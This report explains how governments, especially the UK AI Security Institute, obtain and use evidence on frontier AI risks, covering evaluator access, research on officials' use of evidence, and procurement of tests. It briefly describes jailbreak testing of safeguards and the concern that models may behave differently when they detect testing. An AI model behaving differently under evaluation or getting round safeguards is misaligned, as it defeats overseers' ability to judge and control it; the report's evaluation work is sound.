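# How governments obtain and use evidence on frontier AI risks

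## What governments want to know and how they can find out

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few private companies, usually called developers, train these models and control who may use them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments are concerned because a model that can help a program's owner find security flaws can also help an intruder find them. They have similar concerns about biology, chemistry and models that act on their own. To decide how to respond, a government has to judge how dangerous a given model is, but the developer holds most of the relevant information.

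The developer knows what went into the training data, how the model did in internal tests and what went wrong when staff used it. Outsiders mostly have what the developer publishes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such accounts rarely give the exact test conditions, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome result. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister created Britain's testing body, was blunter in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026): "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

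Governments know things that developers don't. For example, judging whether a chatbot's instructions for a nerve agent would work requires knowing how to make one, and states keep the details secret. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives this as the reason why only governments can run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) on matters of national security. That claim is probably too strong. The institute's American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its task is to lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, so some of the work must be possible without secrets. When an evaluation does require secrets, a developer may not recognise a dangerous answer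 from its own model, and the officials who would recognise it may never see it.

### Safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government body whose technical staff study and test advanced models and report their findings to the rest of government. Britain had the first. According to the OECD, it grew out of a taskforce set up in April 2023 and took its present form after the Bletchley Park summit that November. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI below). The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists weapons, cyber attacks and crime as the institute's concerns and excludes bias and freedom of speech, although Kyle said the institute's work would not change. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026),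 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department in July 2026 and moved the institute to the centre of government. UK AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100.

The American body (the US centre below) also dates from November 2023, when President Biden's administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said its role looked "more or less the same". Its current name, CAISSI, follows President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press figures in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham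 warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count ten countries besides Britain that have set up similar bodies, including France and Japan. Most of these bodies cannot require companies to share their models. UK AISI has no legal power to do so, and the US centre works through voluntary agreements. The main exception is the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies can also stop sharing models for reasons that have little to do with the body itself. In September 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and access took 17 days to return.

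### The ladder of access

How much an assessor can learn about a model depends heavily on the access its developer provides. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the kinds of access into a scheme that can be treated as a series of increasing levels. Suppose an official wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into an electricity company's computers. The table shows which version of that question an assessor could investigate at each level.

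| What the assessor gets | What the assessor can now ask |
|---|---|
| The public product, after release | Will the product on sale help an intruder today? |
| Black-box access before release: sending inputs and reading outputs | Would it help, while the developer can still change the model or hold it back? |
| A version with safeguards removed | How far could an intruder get after beating the safeguards? |
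| Visible reasoning text | When the model failed to break in, was it unable or did it decline to try? |
| Grey-box access: training the model on the assessor's own data, or seeing the probabilities behind its words | How much better does the model get after someone trains it on past break-ins? |
| White-box access: inspecting or altering the model's weights and internal activity | Does the model have skills that no prompt has drawn out? |
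| The developer's internal documents and logs | What did the company's own testers find, and has the model already broken into anything? |

The public product is a poor object of study because it refuses dangerous requests. Developers train their models to decline them and add classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. An assessor who meets a refusal learns little about what the model could do without these safeguards. Companies also cap how many requests a customer may send, which can leave too few trials for a reliable statistic. Any danger that testing does reveal is found only after the public has access to the product.

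Black-box access before release solves the timing problem, but the model still refuses some requests. To get past the refusals, the assessor needs a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse, or permission to switch the classifiers off. Developers frequently supply such versions to the US centre, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Assessors can also estimate how much the protections contribute by testing the same model with and without them.

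Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers. An assessor who can read it may be able to tell whether a model failed to work out an attack or worked one out correctly and then declined to give it. Charnock and colleagues still count this level of access, and access to the helpful-only model, as black-box, since the assessor sees only what the model produces. No one can test every input in such assessments. A poor score may mean that the model is weak, or that elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance, was weak.

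With grey-box access, the assessor can reduce that uncertainty. Training the model further on dangerous material gives a better estimate of the most it can do, and the model's output probabilities let the assessor estimate how often a rare success would occur without having to observe one. White-box access also lets testers alter the model's internal states to look for abilities that questions alone do not reveal, which is one reason many researchers think black-box testing is insufficient. This access is also the riskiest for developers, because an assessor might use it to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can limit this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or by having the assessors work on site.

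A developer can share documents and logs with an assessor who has only black-box access, so they aren't really a higher level of access than the others. How much developers share also varies. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that tests models, only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The assurance has some value, but relying on it means trusting the company being assessed. Full test reports and transcripts would let an assessor see whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to see governance records and interview staff, because some of the risk comes from how a company uses a model internally, before any customer has it. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress at the end of November 2026 to go further and place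 outside evaluators inside the companies.

Lack of time constrains all of this work. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests but can seldom build new ones or find out why an old one failed. A longer window causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one the assessors saw.

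### Routes to evidence

The most direct way for a government to get this evidence is to employ its own testers. UK AISI tests models before and after release, and by May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that have not been released to the public. In-house staff can handle secrets and change the question when a result looks odd. But a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with and without a chatbot needs a laboratory and volunteers, so a government will normally pay an outside organisation that has both to run it.

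When a government buys research, it sets the question. When it gives a grant, the researcher usually has more say over the question, so grants suit problems that nobody yet knows how to specify. UK AISI has more than £15 million for grants, and its research interests include how people could keep control of a system whose aims differ from theirs. Some arrangements fall between the two, such as a joint research agreement that NIST lists between the US centre and OpenMined, a non-profit. NIST also lists an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. In those purchases, the government has leverage as a customer and can use it without a new statute.

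A government can also commission experts to review the existing evidence and report their judgement. Such a report is broad and fairly quick to produce, but it adds no new measurements, so gaps in the existing ones remain. A short example is the letter that UK AISI sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* quotes passages in which the institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, and that it remained "highly uncertain" of this.

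The remaining routes put more of the burden on the developer. A regulator with legal powers can demand documents or access, as the AI Office can under the AI Act. A government can also require or press a company to hire an outside auditor. American developers signed voluntary commitments to external audits at the White House in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. After an accident or an attack, officials can investigate. Unlike a tester, an investigator has logs to read and a specific event to explain, but can start only once somebody has noticed and reported the incident. A White House task force announced in October 2026 has 120 days to complete a review that includes how AI companies report breaches.

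### Four kinds of evidence

These routes can yield different kinds of evidence. Evidence of capability shows what a model can do when a competent tester tries to make it succeed. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported UK AISI's finding that models succeeded at under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025. These figures show a large increase in ability, but not whether any criminal has used it or could get the public version of a model to perform such tasks.

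Evidence of behaviour concerns what a model tends to do when nobody is steering it towards harm. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that UK AISI had found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, though only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model had shown harmful behaviour spontaneously. A lack of harmful behaviour in tests is hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research raised this doubt about the low rate of deception that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

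Governments can assess a developer's safeguards by measuring how much work it takes to get past them. UK AISI measured how long its skilled testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, but the institute still found a way round the protections of every system it tested.

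Real-world incidents provide evidence of actual harm that nobody can dismiss as an artefact of laboratory testing. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which had to take services offline, and that November had seen more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined. But such evidence is available only after the damage is done, and somebody has to establish that AI played a part and how much difference it made. When Burnham spoke, the authorities did not yet know who had carried out the attack on the department.

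### Five questions for every case

The same test result can deserve a lot of trust or very little, depending on how the government obtained it. The answers to five questions explain most of the difference.

- Who chose the question? Developers can influence the scope of an assessment, and ministers can too, as Kyle did when he ruled out bias. A risk that nobody asked about will not appear in the results.
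- Who paid? UK AISI lives on public money. A private auditor often takes its fee from the company it examines, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay.
- What access did the assessor have? This means the rung of the ladder and the number of days, and also whether the developer could withdraw the access.
- Who could check the result? Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make the kind of standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. Institutes have their own reasons for reticence. UK AISI's early policy, as techUK (2024) described it, was to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, and to publish selected results. Repeating a test also requires the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced.
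- What decision followed? This is often the hardest to establish. After UK AISI's letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI under his own chairmanship and set the institute to work on international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. But he had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the letter, and the public record does not show which conversation moved him.

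## What research says about how governments use evidence

Governments rarely record which piece of evidence changed a decision, and Burnham's response to UK AISI's letter is typical. So many things influence a decision that researchers often stop trying to trace the effect of evidence. For this reason, *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of how policy trials influence politicians, measures what the politicians think. In the past decade, economists have also run experiments on officials, and in a few cases they have traced a finding through to a decision.

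### Kinds of use

Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, think that people who study evidence-based policy rely too heavily on the usual picture of it, in which an official has a question, searches for research, weighs the findings and applies them. The American sociologist Carol Weiss had already complicated this picture in the 1970s, after years of work with the US government.

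*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) distinguishes seven meanings of "using research." In two of them, a finding leads fairly directly to a decision, either because a discovery suggests a policy or because officials with a problem look for a missing fact. Officials may also consult researchers as one group among many, cite findings to support a position they already hold, or point to a study in progress as a reason to wait. Research can change how people see a problem over several years, without anyone remembering where the idea came from. Research and policy can also both follow the intellectual fashions of their time.

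According to Alkin and King, in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, writers on evaluation came to distinguish three broad kinds of use: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic. Suppose a transport ministry receives a study showing that lower speed limits save lives. The use is instrumental if the ministry lowers the limit because of the study. It is conceptual if the study leads officials to stop blaming crashes on bad drivers and start thinking about how roads are built. It is symbolic if the minister had already promised a lower limit and quotes the study in a speech.

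Weiss thought that conceptual use mattered more than most people assumed. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes Weiss's view that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". If that is right, counting the decisions that follow directly from a study will miss much of its influence. Counting citations in government documents can overstate that influence, because it includes symbolic use.

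### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied water management, fisheries, crop breeding and climate forecasting to find out why people act on some scientific advice and ignore the rest. They argue, there and in the better-known *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), that advice needs three qualities. It must be salient, meaning that it is relevant to a choice the user faces and arrives at the right time. It must be credible, meaning that the user finds it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It must also be legitimate, meaning that the people affected believe the process was fair and took their interests into account. Each audience judges these qualities for itself, so a report can satisfy ministers but not the people whose livelihoods it affects.

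Advice can seem relevant and credible to the managers who use it while others consider the process unfair, as happened with northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador. Canada's fishery advisory committee had close ties to the fisheries department. Cash and colleagues say that managers generally find advice more relevant and credible when they have a direct relationship with the scientists. But inshore fishermen distrusted the department and thought its politics had influenced the committee. The stock estimates used catch rates from the offshore fleet and could not include the falling catches that inshore crews were reporting. The cod stocks later collapsed. The unfair process probably made the science worse too, because it left out the inshore crews who had seen catches fall.

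Protecting the credibility of research can also make it less relevant. For example, conventional plant breeders kept farmers out of their experiments to standardise field trials, and produced crops that lacked the taste or storage life farmers needed.

*Volcano alert level systems* counts more than 30 case studies behind the 2003 article, but the framework is hard to test. *From regional climate models to usable information* restates the requirement as information being salient, credible and legitimate enough, and Cash and colleagues say only that the threshold varies with the issue and over time. Almost any report's failure to influence policy can therefore be explained afterwards by pointing to a quality it lacked. The framework is probably more useful as a checklist before an assessment begins.

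### What officials do with findings

In 2014 Kathryn Oliver and colleagues systematically reviewed 145 studies, mostly in health, of what helps or hinders policymakers in using evidence. The most common barriers were late results and poor access to good, relevant research. Collaboration between researchers and policymakers was among the most common aids. But much of this literature relies on what people told researchers, and officials may not know what stops them from using evidence.

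If access to research is the main problem, officials who receive good findings should want them, believe them and act on them. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested these steps in Brazil in *How Research Affects Policy*. They offered 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, the result of a trial of an early-childhood programme. Each official received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and stated the most they would give up to see the result. A random draw then set the number of tickets required, so nobody gained by misstating their maximum. Almost everyone bid something, and the average bid was 45 tickets, which the researchers valued at about US$36, or less than 1 per cent of a mayor's monthly pay. But the officials had received the tickets for free, and the experiment does not show that they would spend a municipal budget on research.

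Officials offered about 9 per cent more for large studies than for small ones. To see how far a result then changed their minds, Hjort and colleagues compared them with a Bayesian, someone who combines an old belief with new evidence according to how uncertain each is:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

w = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of study result)

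The variances measure uncertainty, so a precise study gets a high weight, w. On average, the officials behaved as if w were about one third. With that weight, someone who expected a programme to raise test scores by 0.4 standard deviations and then read a result of 0.7 would revise their estimate to about 0.5. About 28 per cent of officials did not change their estimates, and 15 per cent moved them in the wrong direction. Officials could answer only in steps of 0.1, which conceals some small changes and exaggerates others.

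They also gave too little weight to sample size. A Bayesian would weight a study, relative to the prior belief, in proportion to its number of participants. The national American trial had about 38 times as many participants as the Michigan trial, but its relative weight was only 5.4 times as high.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar neglect of precision at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a development programme, then revised them after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville varied both the size of the result and its confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were surer of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Participants as a whole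 responded too little to the width of the interval and changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 per cent larger than a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would, with an interval around that estimate 31 per cent too narrow. The biases of policymakers and researchers did not differ significantly.

Vivalt and Coville found that officials favoured good news, but Hjort and colleagues found no sign of this. In Hjort and colleagues' study in Brazil, the two large trials had also found smaller effects, so bad news tended to come from the more persuasive studies, and the test that separates the influence of good news from that of study size is imprecise. Vivalt and Coville avoided this problem by varying the results at random, but some of their data were hypothetical and only 162 of the 526 people eligible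 at their main workshops took part. The finding that officials neglect precision is firmer, since both teams observed it. This neglect may also be fairly easy to reduce, because participants paid more attention to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of confidence intervals.

### From belief to decision

Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether research findings change policy. At a convention in 2016, they invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about reminder letters, which earlier trials had shown to increase tax payments. About 38 per cent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, callers who did not know which mayors had been invited asked the municipalities whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 32 per cent did. Attending the session raised the chance by an estimated 10 percentage points, but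 with a standard error of 5.3 points, the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 21. The researchers had deliberately chosen a cheap and simple policy, and they accept that a recommendation without any evidence might have worked as well.

American cities often did nothing with evidence they had helped produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) covers 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to government letters and emails. City staff helped design each trial, and the team presented the results to them afterwards. The cities later used the tested version in 27 per cent of cases.

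The strength of the results made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 25 per cent of the changes that appeared to do harm and 30 per cent of those with a statistically significant benefit. They adopted changes with larger effects somewhat more often, but in a sample this small that could be chance. Whether the city had already been sending the letter mattered most. Cities adopted the tested version in 14 of the 21 cases (67 per cent) where they had already been sending the letter, and in 6 of the 52 (12 per cent) where the letter was new. Academics and staff of similar units had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between these two rates, and the actual gap was 55.

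DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap to organisational inertia. A city that already posts a letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so someone only has to change the text. After a trial of a new letter, someone had to decide to send it again, and usually no one did. Cost does not seem to explain the gap, because the pattern was similar for online messages. Whether a letter already existed was not random, so other differences could account for part of the gap, but it remains among trials within the same city. Employees whose cities had dropped successful changes said it would have helped most if their leaders had made the changes a priority, and they ranked stronger evidence near the bottom.

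Evidence from Brazil gives this some support. When DellaVigna and colleagues re-analysed the mayors' data, the session appeared to have more effect in municipalities that already sent some kind of reminder, though they note that another model could explain the same figures. So the barriers that Oliver and colleagues list are real, but removing them may not be enough. The American cities had timely, relevant local results and still did not continue most of the changes that had worked.

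### How governments state their questions

Evidence is more likely to be relevant if the people who will use it help to choose the question. Cash and colleagues describe how farmers and water managers in south-west Nebraska told modellers what they wanted to know about a shrinking aquifer, such as what would happen if regulators capped pumping. The scientists kept control of the modelling and the peer review. A national government can't meet everyone who might know something useful, so it needs more formal methods.

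British government departments publish areas of research interest, which are lists of questions they would like outside researchers to study. Paul Nurse's 2015 review of the UK's research councils encouraged the practice. Academics and funders can use the lists to see what a department is worried about, but unlike a tender, the lists do not specify work that the department will pay for. Annette Boaz and Kathryn Oliver interviewed researchers, civil servants and funders for a 2023 study, and found that academics sometimes had to talk to officials to work out what a question meant. There is little evidence on whether the lists lead to research that changes decisions.

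Horizon scanning is a search for questions that officials haven't thought of and so can't include in a published list. A team collects early signs of change from journals, news and specialists. A panel then scores each one, usually for novelty and possible impact, and discusses the scores before settling on a shortlist. It is hard to judge whether a scan has worked, because a warning that leads a government to prevent harm can later look like a false alarm. A group of conservation scientists reviewed their 2009 scan ten years later and found that some of its topics, including microplastic pollution, had become prominent while others had not emerged. That is a respectable record of spotting issues, but it doesn't show that any government acted sooner because of the scan.

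Structured expert elicitation is for questions that have already been stated but that the data cannot answer. Experts typically give estimates in private, discuss their reasons and revise their estimates, which an organiser then combines. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, the experts also answer test questions to which the organiser knows the answers, giving for each a range that they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. The organiser gives the most weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true value about nine times in ten, and may give none to those whose ranges repeatedly miss it. Scientists used this method to advise the authorities on Montserrat after the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995.

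Elicitation is easier to check than the other two methods, since researchers can hold back some test questions and see how well the experts' combined answers do on them. In these checks, weighting experts by performance has generally done better than a simple average. But the test questions need to resemble the real one, and it is hard to tell whether they do when the event has no precedent.

### Rare, severe and fast-changing risks

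The Brazilian mayors and American city officials could look at effects measured in trials with control groups. Officials preparing for a rare disaster usually have no such measurements. The available studies cover parts of the chain of events, so someone has to judge how the parts fit together. In the Bayesian formula, such indirect evidence gets a low weight (w) and starting beliefs count for more, so two reasonable officials could read the same report and still disagree almost as much as before.

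It is also unclear which way any bias would run. In the experiments, good news meant that a programme worked. With a hazard, good news would mean that a test found no danger, so officials who gave it too much weight would be too easily reassured. But officials who expect to be blamed for a disaster might give more weight to alarming results instead. Neither experiment tested this.

The Brazilian session came from a trusted association of municipalities and university researchers, and Hjort and colleagues say that mayors might respond differently to other sources. If the evidence about a hazard comes from a company that profits from it, officials also have to allow for what the company left out. Acting on the evidence is also far more expensive than sending a reminder letter. When a government closes a fishery, people lose their living even if the scientists turn out to be wrong. Cash and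 colleagues point out that opponents of an assessment's conclusions will stress its uncertainties to damage its credibility. People then also dispute how much evidence is enough, as they have in AI policy.

If a risk changes within months, even a correct report can also be out of date before anyone acts on it. When DellaVigna and colleagues estimate how much the cities lost by dropping successful letters, they assume that a letter's effect stays the same over time. That is reasonable for a parking fine, but less so for a risk that changes quickly. *National Climate Change Risk Assessments to inform adaptation policy priorities*, which discusses the British assessments among others, argues for continuous learning with less emphasis on finished reports. The case for this is stronger for technologies that change faster than climate risk does.

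The finding about inertia seems the most likely to apply to frontier AI, because it concerns how offices work and has little to do with letters. Officials can add a new finding about a familiar hazard to an existing inspection or warning system. For an unfamiliar hazard, somebody has to build the system first, and the American results suggest that good evidence goes unused at this stage. Deciding in advance who will receive a warning and what they must do about it may be part of the remedy. Volcano alert levels work roughly this way.

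## The British institute as a buyer of evidence

British departments publish their areas of research interest, but nobody has to do the research. For a contract, a department has to describe the work well enough for a supplier to price it. Procurement law also makes departments publish notices of most large purchases. UK AISI has bought many tests and studies from outside, and the notices show how its staff turned worries about AI into work that somebody could bid for. The buyer is usually the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT), which the institute was part of until July 2026.

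In its research plans, DSIT cut the institute's annual budget from £66 million to £60 million for 2026/27 to 2029/30. John Healey, the chancellor, added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That is half of what DSIT had planned for those four years, but it is unclear how many years the new money has to cover. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to pressure on governments after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models.

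### From a worry to a purchase

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially if the most advanced models make them worse. The institute also considers whether a government-backed body is the right one to work on a solution. On that basis, it studies cyber attacks, dual-use science (research that could serve weapons as well as medicine), other crime, autonomous systems, society's resilience as AI spreads, and AI's ability to manipulate people. It takes advice on this list from across government and the national security agencies. The agenda does not explain how the institute ranks these risks or give details of its work on dual-use science.

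Cyber attacks are the easiest of these risks to follow from initial concern to contract. The institute starts with a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a harm. It works on cyber risk models with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research. Suppose a criminal gang wanted to use a chatbot to shut down a water company. The gang would have to learn the layout of the company's network, find a flaw in its software, write a program to exploit the flaw and stay hidden until it reached the pumps. UK AISI asks which of these capabilities a model could supply, and how much expertise the gang would need to obtain them from the model. The steps that most gangs can't manage today matter most, because a capable model would make the biggest difference there.

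Next, testers have to turn each capability into a task that a computer can mark. A common form is the capture-the-flag exercise. The testers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a security flaw, and a model that returns the string has probably exploited the flaw. When it wrote the agenda, the institute had more than 80 automated cyber tests, the hardest of which required roughly expert skill. It also has specialists probe models by hand, because automated tests often fail to show a model's full ability.

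The government has paid outsiders for such work from the beginning. The taskforce that became the institute paid the security company Trail of Bits £406,100 to develop evaluations of cyber capabilities, according to DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). There was no competition for the contract because DSIT held that no other company could do the work. Pattern Labs also got a cyber evaluation contract without competition in early 2024 (DSIT, 2024). It was initially worth £195,434, and DSIT later extended it and raised its value by 50%.

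Specifications are harder to find than prices. One for cyber work, *Accessible Cyber Attacks Evaluations and Research*, survives as a copy on Intelapp, a commercial tender site. DSIT wanted a plan for testing the capabilities that would signal a substantial rise in the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what people can do without AI. The supplier had to design the tests and also argue that they covered everything important and that each was robust. UK AISI could challenge these arguments only if its own staff knew enough to see what was missing.

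A £545,000 contract from December 2024 closely follows the institute's chain of reasoning. DSIT (2025) asked for capture-the-flag tasks that would each test one capability a model would need for an offensive cyber attack. The notice lists the supplier as "Rethinks Priorities" of San Francisco, presumably the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In July 2025 the organisation's British arm won a much larger contract, announced in DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). Eighteen suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. DSIT first estimated the value at £2.5 million but signed for £5 million, and the notice does not explain the increase. It describes the work only as high-quality research and evaluations to support decision-makers, so outsiders can learn less from it about the question DSIT wanted answered than they can from the earlier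 notice.

Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, another copy on a tender site, lists the work required under a chemistry and biology contract. The supplier was to write questions or tasks, produce marking schemes, have human experts attempt the same tasks for comparison, and provide experts to grade answers. UK AISI was buying a test that its staff could then use on one model after another, not findings about a model.

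### How far quality outweighs price

In the competition for the £5 million contract, quality counted for 70 per cent of the marks, price for 20 and social value (wider benefits, such as training or local jobs) for 10. Two invented bids can illustrate the effect of these weights. DSIT did not publish its formula for the price marks, so the example uses a common one, in which the cheapest bidder gets all 20 marks and any other bidder gets 20 × the lowest price ÷ its own price.

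| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £5 million | £4 million |
| Panel's score for quality, out of 100 | 80 | 65 |
| Quality marks, out of 70 | 56 | 45.5 |
| Price marks, out of 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Social value marks, out of 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 78 | 71.5 |

Bid A wins comfortably although it costs £1 million more. To beat it on price alone, B would have to bid less than £2.375 million, under half of A's price. Each extra point from the quality panel is worth 0.7 marks, and to offset this a rival must bid 3.5 per cent below the dearer price. If one bid leads by 29 quality points or more, the other cannot win on price, even with a bid of zero.

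These weights are sensible if a bad test could lead ministers to believe that a dangerous model is safe. But they also mean that if the panel overrated A by five points, that error alone could lead the institute to pay £875,000 too much. The panel scores the bids before anyone has built the test, so it is partly judging how well each bidder writes proposals.

### Other ways to pay for research

In January 2025, DSIT said in its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* that it was considering a framework for frontier AI research worth about £19.5 million over three years. A framework settles the suppliers and main terms once, so that later orders can be placed quickly, without a full competition for every test. This one would have covered nine fields, from chemistry and biology to persuasion, at an average of £6.5 million a year, or about a tenth of the institute's budget.

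DSIT expected to publish the contract notice on 1 May 2025 but warned suppliers that the procurement might not go ahead, and it is unclear whether it did. That summer DSIT was still buying through a government-wide list of AI suppliers, which it used for the £5 million cyber contract and for *Human Participant Recruitment and Platform Support*, a contract to find people for the institute's studies.

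The institute can also sign one contract and decide on the projects later. It has a £3 million arrangement of this kind with the consultancy Frontier Economics, running from January 2025 to January 2027 according to the contract notice (DSIT, 2025). For each project, the two sides agree a statement of work setting out the results the institute wants. This suits research, because the answer to one question often determines the next question. But Frontier Economics had to compete only once, for the whole £3 million, and the notice does not list the projects.

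In October 2024 UK AISI wanted to "massively increase" its stock of evaluations and hired Smarter Society, a small British company, to administer a fund for buying them. The contract was worth £2.3 million (DSIT, 2025). It isn't clear from the notice how much of that was for evaluations and how much for administration.

Other contracts are for studies. UK AISI's agenda includes the risk to critical infrastructure when operators build AI into their core systems. In this case, unlike that of the gang and the water company, the company has installed the AI itself. DSIT awarded RAND Europe, a research institute, a £348,959 contract from January to July 2026 to develop ways of identifying and monitoring such risks (DSIT, 2026). The intended users include government departments and regulators.

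The institute also gives grants. Its Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project in 2025, and DSIT (2025) invited proposals both within and outside the institute's priority areas. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put the fund's total at £5 million, enough for 25 to 100 projects. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total funding and 60 projects on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In November 2024 it tried a bounty programme for new tests of dangerous capabilities.

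The government has also paid for a new centre. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) sets out a contract, worth £10.5 million before tax, for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to develop ways to test AI systems from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded the contract without competition and does not mention UK AISI in the notice. The centre will concentrate on highly capable systems, so its work seems likely to overlap to some extent with UK AISI's own work on the science of evaluation.

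### What the notices leave out

DSIT publishes these notices to record awards, and the most important thing they omit is what the supplier later found. The confidentiality policy in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also makes it hard to connect a purchase with a conclusion. For example, the institute's finding that models could do about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025 may rest partly on tasks that it bought. Only its internal records could show which supplier wrote those tasks, or whether they were any good.

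The notices also contain little information about access. In 2024 DSIT paid the British AI company Faculty £298,630 to map how attackers might get past the safeguards of selected closed-source systems (DSIT, 2024). UK AISI wanted the results for its own threat models, so it was buying part of a risk model. The notice does not make clear whether Faculty had privileged access to those systems or worked with the public products, though this makes a large difference to what it could have found.

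Some notices are late or hard to find. DSIT published the notice for the £545,000 cyber tasks two days after the contract ended, under the category "Surveillance system". The notice for the Smarter Society contract came six months after the work finished. Another, for a review of the institute's own methods, is titled only "Justification". Anyone outside government searching for AI safety contracts while the work was under way would have missed all three.

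### Make or buy

An organisation can employ people to do a job or pay another organisation to do it, a choice economists call make-or-buy. Buying works best when the buyer can describe the job in advance and check the result, as a department can when it buys desks. Testing a new AI model is harder to specify because the model's early behaviour may give testers reason to change their questions.

Buying evidence can be fast. Bids for the infrastructure study closed on 5 December 2025, DSIT chose RAND Europe two weeks later, and the contract began on 5 January. Few government bodies could recruit a team in a month. The contract for the £545,000 cyber tasks, by contrast, began more than three months after bids closed. In that time the AI Security Institute published its test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too early to use any of the new tasks.

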